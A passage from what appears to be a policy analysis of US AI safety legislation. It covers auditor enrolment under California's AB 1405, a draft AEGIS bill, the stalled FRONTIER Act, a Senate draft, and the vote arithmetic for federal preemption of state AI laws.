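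AB 1405, a more modest proposal from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct. The state would then have a record of who was auditing AI systems, and complaints might reveal an auditor who repeatedly ignored problems. But enrolment would not establish that an auditor was competent. The AEGIS draft's registration requirement has the same limitation, and a developer could advertise a "registered" evaluator to customers who assumed that an official had checked the evaluator's work.

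### Where the bills stand

None of the federal proposals has become law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further progress by September. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. The AEGIS proposal was still an early private draft in November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

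*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September. The draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two days after that report, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026).

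According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), members of both parties want compulsory safety frameworks for frontier developers, but divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats by Lau and colleagues' count, so they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that get most bills past a filibuster. President Trump could still veto the result. The most obvious concession Democrats can offer is to let federal law override state law. If they make that concession in return for a register of evaluators whom developers choose and pay, they will have little left to offer when they later want licences, random assignment or government checks.
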